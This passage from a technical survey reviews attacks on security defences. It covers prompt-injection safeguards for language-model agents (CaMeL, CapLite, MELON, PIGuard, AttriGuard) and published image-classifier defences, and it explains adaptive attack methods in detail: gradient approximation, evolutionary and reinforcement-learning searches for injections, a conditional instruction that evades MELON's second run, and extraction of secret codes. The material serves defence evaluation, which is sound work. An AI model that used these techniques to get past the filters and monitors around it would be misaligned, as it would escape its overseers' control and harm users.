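A proof about a whole computer system is also limited because it concerns a model of the system. Böhme's main example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, with 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. Researchers proved that it does not leak confidential information. Four years later, the Spectre attack extracted secrets by measuring small differences in how long the processor took. The mathematics was correct, but the proof had not covered timing. Herley and van Oorschot argue in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that only observation can establish how well a mathematical model fits the world.

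An attacker still has work to do after a defence is proved secure, and the proof's assumptions are a good place to begin. A survey, *SoK* (Böhme, 2024), describes how Bognar and colleagues examined two "provably secure" designs for small computers, identified nine assumptions, and found a way to exploit every one.

### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

Prompt injection has no obvious counterpart to the size of a change, since an attacker can write anything in an email. Some designers therefore accept that the language model will sometimes follow injected instructions, and try to guarantee what happens next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

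The best-known design of this type is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It uses two language models, or two copies of the same one. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads untrusted material and returns values, but cannot call any tools. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the sensitive steps against security policies.

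Suppose a user asks for today's schedule to be emailed to John Doe. The program reads the calendar, has the quarantined model tidy up the text, and sends the result to Doe's address. An attacker who has planted instructions in a calendar entry cannot add a second email or change the recipient, because the planning model set the steps and the recipient before the program read the calendar. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the attacker can still change the email's contents.

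CaMeL is secure by design in a looser sense than randomised smoothing, because it came without a comparable proof. Garby and colleagues found two leaks in the way it tracks information. The first arises because CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program runs the line that changes it. If a program changes a variable only for customers with low balances, the variable stays unmarked for a customer with a high balance, and its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. The second leak is in the loop that retries a failed program. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and because CaMeL doesn't track information through the loop, an attacker could repeat this to recover the whole secret.

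CaMeL nonetheless protects agents well in tests. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran it with 15 openly available language models, most of them small, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 when the agents had no defence. But with no attack present, agents using CaMeL completed only 24.9% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for undefended agents, and processed more than three times as much text.

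On a different benchmark, *ActGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL let no attacks through but completed no tasks, while an undefended agent completed about 35% under attack. An agent that did nothing would have matched CaMeL's score. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, makes the general point that a monitor that refuses every action is trivially secure, so designers have to measure usefulness separately.

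*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will lose fewer tasks as language models get better at planning and writing code. This is probably half right. Some of the lost tasks in Xu and colleagues' tests came from programs that would not run, up to 68% of cases with one model, and models that write better code should fix that. But Garby and colleagues traced a large loss to CaMeL's policies. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with one language model and 34 with another when its policy checks were off, but only 18 with either when they were on. A better model would still be unable to complete tasks that the policies forbid. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes a similar loss in other defences when the right next step depends on what the agent reads.

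The checks also seem to make very little difference on that benchmark. Five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs with the checks off, and none in 588 with them on. But the benchmark's nine attacks were fixed in advance, so this result again covers only attacks from a list. A determined attacker would look for the cases that the checks exist to stop.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative on a small programming language whose tracking they proved sound with a machine-checked proof. Their agent completed 31 to 36 of the 48 runs, depending on the model, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the agent did so after the attacker had rewritten the file. To make such tasks possible, the planning model is allowed to mark certain untrusted data as acceptable before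 the agent reads it. Removing that permission blocks the attack, but also makes the task impossible when nobody has tampered with the file.

Xu and colleagues' own design, CapLite, is stricter. Before reading anything, it sets which changes the agent may make, and it allows a payment or message only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other deciding detail. No attack succeeded in the same 13,935 trials. When there was no attack, CapLite completed 28.1% of tasks, only a little more than CaMeL. The rate was low partly because users often describe a recipient without naming them.

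A guarantee of this sort covers a specific system and does not automatically extend to adaptations of it. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's central idea to agents that type commands into a computer and found no clear reduction in successful attacks, though that result applies only to the adapted version.

Dongol proved, again with a computer checking the steps, that if a monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, the injection can leak nothing beyond what the task itself could disclose. Withdrawing the tools just after that first reading gives the injected instruction time to act. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single tool call, on a schedule the attacker fixed beforehand, and it covers leaks but not other unwanted actions. The defence also restricts legitimate work, since an agent that loses its email tool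 on opening a message cannot reply to it.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, separates proof from measurement most clearly. His system ranks every input by the channel it came through, from operator to user to documents to the web. An input's wording does not affect its rank, and anything made from several inputs takes the lowest rank among them. Ordinary code, which no model can influence, chooses the operation and permits an outside action only if the inputs controlling it rank high enough. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 combinations of inputs without finding a counterexample, and a further proof extends the result to longer chains. Injected text therefore cannot authorise an action even if the model obeys it completely.

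A planted instruction can still spoil the answer. When asked to summarise the relationship between two characters, the model followed one and wrote a haiku about them. Shkolnikov reduced such failures by having the model first strip commands out of lower-ranked text. This raised the share of injections resisted from 27% to 94% for fixed attacks, and the system resisted 87% when the attacker adapted. Quality on ordinary tasks fell from 77% to 73%, a difference of one task out of 30. The restriction on actions is probably a bigger drawback in daily use. The assistant cannot pay an invoice based on the invoice's text alone, so someone with authority has to approve the payment.

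The adaptive attackers also tried 12 times to trigger an outside action and failed every time. Those failures alone are compatible with a success rate as high as 22%. Almost all the confidence in the defence comes from the proof, which holds only if the system labels every input with the right channel and nobody has tampered with the code that checks and carries out the actions.

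## Attacks on published image-classifier defences

Most defences come without a proof of robustness, so researchers can judge them only by attacking them. Image-classifier defences have the longest record of such attacks. Three re-evaluations, published in 2017, 2018 and 2020, covered 32 defences in total, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini worked on all three.

Most of the tests used one of two collections of small pictures: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes. In the two later studies, the attacker could usually change every colour value in a picture by up to a fixed amount, most often 8 of its 255 steps. People can hardly see such a change. (Cohen and colleagues' certificates use a different limit, on the total change across the whole picture.)

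### Ten detectors

By 2017 designers had largely failed to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, and many were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on the subject. They considered an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one with white-box access to it, and one who knows how it was trained but has to train a copy on other data.

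Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against an attacker unaware of them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack. One detector, which inspected the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples made by simple methods. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of ordinary pictures. With white-box access, they got past all ten detectors. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

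Hendrycks and Gimpel had found a clear statistical difference between ordinary digits and adversarial ones. Carlini and Wagner traced it to the edges of the images, where MNIST pixels are nearly always exactly zero but the attacks had left faint marks. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10, where images have no blank border. The detector's original results had looked good because it relied on how particular attacks altered MNIST images, and an attacker who knew this could leave the edge pixels unchanged.

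The detector that was hardest to defeat ran the classifier 30 times with random parts of the network switched off and rejected a picture if the answers varied too much. It looked fairly effective against Carlini and Wagner's first white-box attack, catching 60% of the adversarial examples. They found that the number they were trying to minimise varied too widely in size for the search to handle. They then searched for a picture that several randomly thinned copies of the network would all mislabel in the same way, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, and they called randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

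### Gradients that lead nowhere

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defences whose designers argued for white-box security without a mathematical proof, though the designers of one had proposed it more as a way of studying adversarial examples than as a defence. The attackers had white-box access and kept to the limits that each paper had set.

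Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues call this "obfuscated gradients" when the defence's design causes it. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to one decimal place before classification, and the classifier's score for the correct label is 3 − 5*r*, where *r* is the rounded value of one pixel. A pixel at 0.43 rounds to 0.4, so the score is 1.0. Raising the pixel to 0.431 or 0.44 leaves the score unchanged. The slope is zero there and almost everywhere else, so an attacker who follows the slope never moves. But a pixel at 0.46 rounds to 0.5, which lowers the score to 0.5. Rounding has removed the slope that would guide the attacker without moving the adversarial example any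 further away.

To recover the slope, the attacker runs the defence unchanged when computing the score, but treats the rounding as if it returned its input unchanged when computing the gradient. This substitute has a slope of 1, so the overall slope becomes −5 × 1 = −5, and the attacker knows to raise the pixel. After a few small steps, the pixel passes 0.45 and the score drops. The substitute slope is slightly wrong, but rounding changes a value so little that the slope points roughly the right way, and errors tend to average out over many steps. Athalye and colleagues named this technique backward pass differentiable approximation. It works on real defences that round pixel values to reduce the number of colour levels in a picture, and on JPEG compression.

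A defence can also hide the gradient with randomness. If it resizes each picture at random, the slope an attacker computes for one resizing may be wrong for the next. Suppose five random resizings give slopes of +3, −1, +2, −2 and +3 for the same pixel. An attacker who looks at only one has a two-in-five chance of moving the pixel the wrong way. The average slope is +1, so raising the pixel helps the attacker on average. This works because the average of the slopes is the slope of the average score, which the attacker wants to change.

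Xie and colleagues proposed a defence that resized and padded pictures at random. Their own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy on pictures it had originally labelled correctly, and they dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients over random draws and reduced the accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Averaging over ten draws per step was enough against another randomised defence.

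Some defences mask gradients by running an image through a network repeatedly, so that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows without limit. PixelDefend, which used a generative model to purify images, had a reported accuracy of 46% under attack. Replacing the purifying step with the identity function, only when computing gradients, reduced this to 9%.

### An adaptive attack, step by step

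Designers took note of these results. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that hardly any defences were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether this had made defences any better, they picked thirteen from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and attacked them with white-box access. Twelve protected image classifiers and one protected speech recognition. Most of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks, yet all thirteen defences did substantially worse than reported. Twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the result, and the other did not reply.

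The attack on a detector by Roth and colleagues shows how such an attack is put together. It starts with reading the paper and the code. A classifier gives every possible label a score and chooses the highest. Roth's detector measures how far the winning label *y* leads each rival *i*, and compares that lead with the average lead when random noise *δ* is added to the picture:

*D* = [*z*_y(*x*) − *z*_i(*x*)] − average over *δ* of [*z*_y(*x* + *δ*) − *z*_i(*x* + *δ*)].

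Here *z* stands for the scores and *x* for the picture. The detector rejects the picture if *D* is above a threshold for any rival.

Next, the attacker states the assumption behind the defence, which here is that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary pictures. An example with invented numbers shows why this looked true. An ordinary picture of a dog has a lead of 6 without noise and 5 with it, so *D* is 1. An attack that pushes the wrong label as hard as possible produces a lead of 30 that noise cuts to 12, so *D* is 18. An attack that makes the smallest possible change produces a lead of 0.5 that noise turns into a deficit of 6, so *D* is 6.5. A threshold of 3 catches both attacks, the first because it makes the classifier too confident and the second because its result is too fragile. An adversarial example does not need to have either property.

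The attacker then needs a loss, a single number for the search to minimise, which should be low only when the attack gets past every part of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary picture *x*ₜ from another class and minimised

‖*z*(*x*′) − *z*(*x*ₜ)‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the scores of the altered picture *x*′ and those of the ordinary one. If the scores match, the classifier gives the wrong label and does so with ordinary confidence.

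Tramèr and colleagues used projected gradient descent to optimise the loss. This method repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, while keeping it within 8 levels of its original value on a scale of 0 to 255. The altered pictures always fooled the classifier, and the detection rate fell to 17%, from the 71.4% that Roth and colleagues had reported. A version of the detector that used ten sources of noise and more computation detected only 10%, because it needed looser thresholds to avoid rejecting ordinary pictures. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the loss over noisy copies of the altered picture, so that its scores would also be robust to noise, and the detection rate fell to zero.

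Roth and colleagues had also tried averaging over noise, which was the right technique. It failed because they used the usual loss, which keeps pushing the confidence up.

The last step, if the attack ever fails, is to check that the optimiser works, because a poor search can give the same result as a good defence. Another of the thirteen defences, a group of networks trained to disagree with one another, had a reported accuracy of 48.4% against changes of up to 1% of the brightness range. Its designers had stopped their main attacks after ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced the accuracy to 26%. With 50 steps it was 20%, and with 250 steps it was 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Repeating the attack from other starting points reduced it to 7%, and repeating a different kind of attack a few times reduced it to 0%.

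### Signs of a weak evaluation

Mistakes like this recur so often that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, compiled a checklist. Many of its items are simple tests of logic that anyone can apply to published results. The following are warning signs:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack. The many-step attack is strictly more powerful, so its search has probably got stuck.
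- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. Someone with white-box access can run any black-box attack as well, so the gradients are probably misleading.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker. Every change that the smaller budget allows is still available.
- The classifier does better than guessing under an enormous budget. An attacker who can change each value by half the brightness range can turn every picture into the same plain grey.
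- Random changes find adversarial examples that the optimised attack missed. A working search should not lose to luck.
- Doubling the number of steps raises the success rate. The search had not finished, and hardly any realistic attacker could afford 100 steps but not 1,000.
- The designers tested only with the attack they used in training, or with several near-copies of one attack. The model may have learned to mask gradients against that attack, and its near-copies will fail for the same reason.
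- The attack still fails when the defence's randomness or protective parts are switched off. A bug in the attack is then a likelier explanation than a good defence.
- The results leave out accuracy on unaltered pictures, or the rate of false alarms. A detector that rejects everything catches every attack.
- The threat model is vague, or there is no public code. No experiment can refute a vague claim, and missing code makes checking slow. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them.

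Tramèr and colleagues found one of these signs in a defence that combined many networks through an error-correcting code. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy with changes of half the brightness range. Guessing among the ten classes gets about 10%, so an attack that worked could not have left accuracy that high. The designers had taken the steep fall in the same accuracy curve as evidence that they were not masking gradients. The attack had failed because a chain of logarithms made the arithmetic unstable. Removing the chain and making a few standard improvements to the attack reduced accuracy at the usual size of change from 57% to under 5%.

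Carlini and colleagues rightly warn that their checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not meet every item, and Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning sign in the published tests of Roth's detector.

### What the breaks predicted

From the results of attacks on published defences in 2017 and 2018, designers could learn something about the defences of 2020, mostly about what would fail.

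Athalye and colleagues argued that masking gradients does not protect a classifier. Xiao and colleagues later built a defence that deliberately masked them by keeping only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, so that tiny changes to a picture made the scores jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the picture, and the defence's accuracy collapsed under their attack. On first reading, they thought ME-Net, which deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the picture, was too similar to defences that others had already broken. They were right, although ME-Net kept some accuracy under their attack. Roth's detector was based on the same mistake that designers made in 2017, when they assumed that features of existing attacks were properties of all adversarial examples. Hosseini and colleagues independently found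 almost the same attack on it, which suggests that its designers could have found it too.

Predictions about which defences would last were less accurate. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner considered randomisation the most promising direction, though they said it would need a way to stop adversarial examples from transferring between models, which nobody had found. A year later, attacks reduced the accuracy of two randomised defences to zero. Tramèr and colleagues initially believed that one of the thirteen defences they studied, a set of adversarially trained detectors, would resist their attacks. They broke it too, though it kept more of its accuracy than most.

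The table gives their results for six defences on CIFAR-10. The attack budget is 8/255 or very close to it, except for the networks trained to disagree, where it is about a third as large.

| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | After Tramèr and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest signals only, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
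| Networks trained to disagree | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% |
| Mixing each picture with others, with adversarial training | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Adversarially trained detectors used as a classifier | 55% | 37% |

The reasons for failure carried over from one defence to another better than the attacks did. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and many designers had made the mistake of testing their defence with an attack that had broken a different one. They point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. Past breaks therefore give designers a fairly reliable list of ideas to avoid, but much less help in choosing a good one.

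### Why adversarial training held up better

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues failed to push two of the nine defences below their designers' claims, and both used adversarial training. The stronger was by Madry and colleagues, who chose the network's weights *θ* to solve

min over *θ* of the average over pictures of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) ],

where *y* is the correct label, *L* measures how wrong the network is, and *δ* may change each pixel value by at most 8 of its 255 steps. This is the defender's problem from game theory again, with the weights as the defence and *δ* as the attack. Training solves it approximately. The program takes a batch of pictures, runs projected gradient descent against the network as it currently stands, adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered pictures correctly, and repeats with the next batch.

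Each training step thus uses a new attack, optimised against the network's latest weights. One of the 2017 detectors was instead a network trained to recognise adversarial examples made in advance against an unprotected network. It caught 98.5% of new examples made in the same way, but when Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger.

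Adversarial training also needs a strong attack in its training loop. "Thermometer encoding" masks gradients by replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, using their own attack in the loop, and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The masking had also kept the training attack from finding adversarial examples, so the network never learned to resist them. The same thing happened to the strongest-signals defence and to ME-Net in 2020.

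Adversarial training also makes a defence easier to test. It adds no rounding, randomness or other obstacle to the search, so attackers' gradients remain useful and a failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness. Madry's network scored 47% in 2018. An old copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, with entries up to late 2020, lists it at 44.04%, a small drop for a defence that so many people had attacked. Adversarial training also accounts for much of the accuracy that remained after the attacks in the table above. The defence that mixes pictures ended at 43.9%, but the adversarially trained network underneath it scored 42.5% by itself, so the mixing added almost nothing.

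RobustBench is a public ranking of defended classifiers, which it tests with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) based its entry rules on the lessons of 2018: a defence must have gradients that are generally not zero, use no randomness, and run no optimisation loop when it classifies a picture. The best entry in late 2020 had a robust accuracy of 65.87%. The current record on CIFAR-10, for changes of at most 8/255 to each value, is 73.71%, set by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked that model first in June 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead ranks a model called MeanSparse first, at 75.28%, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10%. RobustBench records the lowest accuracy that any credible attack has achieved, which may explain the gap.

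After years of work, the most robust network still gets more than a quarter of the pictures wrong when an attacker makes changes that people can hardly see. An ordinary network in the same ranking gets 94.78% right without an attack and none with one. Bunzel matched 96 defended models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and found that the defended ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures. The most robust network does better, with 93.68% accuracy on such pictures, but the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. Certified defences had not solved the problem by 2022, when *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* judged them still less robust than adversarial training.

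### How far the results reach

The 32 defences are not a random sample. The 2017 study covered the first seven papers on detection, and the 2018 study covered every qualifying defence at one conference, so nobody could have picked the easy targets. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences for variety, reported on every one and broke them all, but this does not show how often defences fail in general. All 32 came from research papers, and companies may protect their systems quite differently, for instance by limiting queries.

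The attacks also cover only a narrow set of changes. A network trained to withstand small changes to every pixel has not learned to withstand other kinds of change. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable example, since adversarial training helps on average across the collection of distortions it came from. But the result shows that a network's place in the ranking is a poor guide to its performance outside the stated budget.

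Carlini and colleagues accept that the budget is artificial, but argue that a classifier which fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. That is plausible if the attacker can upload a picture file, but less obvious if they have to hold an object up to a camera and cannot set individual pixel values.

Each attack result is an upper limit on a defence's true robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it. Some limits are much tighter than others, so the results can't be used to rank the defences that survive. Madry's 44% comes after years of attempts by many groups. A slow defence can look better than a fast one just because attackers give up on it sooner. The 43.9% for the defence that mixes pictures comes from one group, which stopped early because each test took so much computation. One version of ME-Net needs about a second of processing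 for every picture, so Tramèr and colleagues reused the attack that had worked best on the faster version. It cut the slow version's accuracy to 13%, and they made no further attempt.

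## Attacks on published language-model defences

Designers of image defences had taken up adaptive testing by 2020, but designers of language-model defences mostly went back to static attacks. They took jailbreaks and prompt injections that had worked on earlier models and counted how many their defence stopped, or they ran a ready-made search program without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than image-defence testing was a decade earlier. In October 2025 they published attacks on twelve defences, most of whose designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

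### Twelve defences and one loop

The twelve defences belong to four families. Three use prompting, which changes the text the model reads. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording found by gradient search to suppress known jailbreaks. Three more retrain the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign against prompt injection. Four are filters, separate classifiers that block text that looks malicious: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a secret. Data Sentinel, for example, instructs a detector model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead.

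Every attack follows the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them by how the defended system responds, and uses the most promising to guide the next proposals. How the attacker runs the loop depends on access. With white-box access, gradients can indicate which words to change, and Nasr and colleagues used this method against RPO. With black-box access that included the model's word probabilities, they used reinforcement learning to train an attacking language model to propose inputs like those that had scored well. With access to outputs alone, they used an evolutionary search in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the better attempts so far. Against filters, the search also used the filter's confidence score. Contestants in a prize competition ran the loop by hand and beat every challenge.

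The score has to reward partial success. A score that recorded only whether an attack had worked would give the search no way to improve on failed attempts, just as a classifier that rounds its inputs gives a gradient attack no useful gradient. In the evolutionary search, a second language model therefore scored each attempt from 1 to 10.

Reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO and on all of them against Circuit Breakers. It made StruQ's model print the attacker's phrase in every test. It also got past Data Sentinel and made the protected model do the attacker's task instead of the user's, with more than 80% accuracy. Against the other defences, Nasr and colleagues ran the evolutionary search on 80 cases from AgentDojo. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

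| Defence | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

MetaSecAlign is missing from the table because it is a separate model, a retrained version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Its designers reported that 2% of AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against it. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the retraining cut the success rate of static attacks from 35% to 5%, but it cut the success rate of the adaptive search only from 100% to 96%.

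PIGuard resisted attacks best, letting 71% through, but agents that used it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as undefended agents. Overblocking may not fully explain PIGuard's better resistance, because Protect AI's detector reduced ordinary task completion by the same amount and still let 90% of attacks through. The 90% figure excludes some attack goals that the detector happened to make impossible.

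The agent's underlying model can matter more than the defence around it. The static attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a static test on that model cannot show whether a defence works. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break these combinations of model and defence too, but they didn't test this.

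Few criminals in 2025 had the resources of this group, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For reinforcement learning, they used a private model with no safety training. The evolutionary search needed far fewer resources. They allowed it 800 queries per case, but on Gemini 2.5 Pro the median successful search took between 13 and 46, depending on the defence. Feedback is probably harder for a real attacker to get. Someone who plants an instruction in a stranger's email usually can't see what the assistant does with it, and would have to practise on a copy of the system.

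Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve defences for variety, so the results do not show what share of all such defences would fail. They also left out designs such as CaMeL, which plan the agent's steps before it reads untrusted text, because the attack would be certain to fail against them in most cases.

### What it is worth to know the defence

The attack on MELON, one of the twelve, also shows how much an attacker gains by knowing how a defence works. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from planted text, and MELON raises an alarm.

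With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, an evolutionary search given no information about MELON succeeded in 76% of the 80 cases. Some of its injections happened to work only in the normal run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search a full description of MELON, it soon found a more reliable method, which was to plant a conditional instruction that the agent follows during the user's task but ignores when summarising. This raised the success rate to 95%, or about 15 more cases.

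The 19-point gain comes from one defence on one model, so it is weak evidence of how much such knowledge helps in general. Nasr and colleagues also say that their search varies a lot from run to run. The uninformed attack was already so successful that the gain could not have exceeded 24 points. The uninformed attacker also wasn't really an outsider, since it saw how the defended system responded to every attempt. MELON depends on the attacker not knowing about the second run, so disclosure can weaken it more than Spotlighting, which has little for an attacker to discover.

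In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) attacked eight defences on agents built from two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. They had white-box access and used a gradient method to find a string of characters that, when placed beside the planted instruction, made the agent likely to call the attacker's tool. Every attack succeeded in more than half of the 100 test cases.

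Much of that success had nothing to do with knowing the defence. A plain planted instruction worked on the undefended Llama agent only 9% of the time, so the optimised strings did better against a defended agent than plain text did against an undefended one. To separate the two effects, Zhan and colleagues took strings optimised against an agent with no defence, tried them on two defences, and compared them with strings built for those defences:

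| Defence and model | String built for no defence | String built for this defence |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text, Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Filter for improbable text, Llama | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing, Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing, Llama | 8% | 54% |

Fitting the attack to the defence added between 26 and 52 points. These gains are not quite comparable with MELON's 19, because the MELON attacker could adapt by trial and error in both conditions, but they are a reason to expect the gain to differ between defences. Zhan and colleagues attacked each defence separately, so they don't know whether several together would have held out longer. They also did not measure how the defences affected ordinary tasks.

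### Later tests and their attackers

Researchers ran many more adaptive tests in 2026, and the results ranged from almost complete failure to almost complete success. Much of the variation comes from who attacked and how hard they tried.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven of the defences that Nasr and colleagues had attacked, this time on the small model Qwen3-4B. They ran several static attacks and six black-box adaptive attacks, and took the most successful of each kind for every defence. Averaged across the defences, the best static attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. This gap was 20.1 percentage points, compared with 11.5 on a Llama model.

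The two averages come from different cases, though. The static figure covers 420 cases, while the adaptive figure covers 40 from what the researchers call a "vulnerable subset", because running every adaptive attack on all the cases would have taken too many resources. If those 40 were already easier to attack, part of the gap comes from the choice of cases rather than from adaptation. The attacks may also have been weaker than Nasr and colleagues' search, which would make the gap too small. The direction of the gap is believable, but its size is uncertain.

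The same researchers also introduced their own defence, RETA, which trains a model to check whether each action follows from the user's task. None of the six adaptive attacks succeeded against RETA more than 10% of the time.

AttriGuard also did well when its designers tested it. Before the agent calls a tool, AttriGuard runs that step again with the outside text rewritten to remove anything that sounds like an instruction. If the agent no longer makes the call, AttriGuard attributes the call to the outside text and blocks it. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, adapted Nasr and colleagues' attack and ran it with full knowledge of the defence and what they describe as substantial query budgets. The attack succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defences that had done well in static tests.

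This comparison shows that the attack works in general, but not that it is well suited to AttriGuard. Most designers of the image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also tried adaptive attacks. AttriGuard's designers say that it is not provably robust, so 6.6% is best read as a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. They also exclude cases where the user hands the decision to the untrusted text, such as asking the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list that an attacker can edit.

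*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studied a chatbot with three secret codes in its standing instructions. An automated attacker, playing the user, tried to extract the codes, making ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds. The attacker and the chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding warnings never to reveal the codes delayed the attacker for 49 rounds, and putting security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions delayed it for 277. After 25 rounds the second defence had leaked only a harmless phrase, so a short test would have made it look strong.

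Only configurations with output filtering had no recorded leaks. The filter is ordinary software that blocks any reply containing text from the instructions, and it was tested in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. But Deep and colleagues also counted leaks by searching replies for exact matches. If the chatbot had spelled a code from the instructions backwards, the filter would have passed the reply and the scorer would have recorded no leak. The design of the test therefore made a perfect result almost automatic. The researchers acknowledge that encoded leaks could escape both checks. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and they recommend its product in the paper.

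The other defences also performed better than the headline suggests. With all of them except the output filter switched on together, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but no reply contained a whole code.

Attacks also improve as models do. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that static injections had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. They built an attack in which sixteen agents search for an injection, sharing notes and their best attempts and making up to 320 queries in total. They tested it on 100 cases in which the attacker's goal was harmless but irrelevant to the user's task, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the user was booking a tutor, so a model could not resist just by recognising that an action was dangerous.

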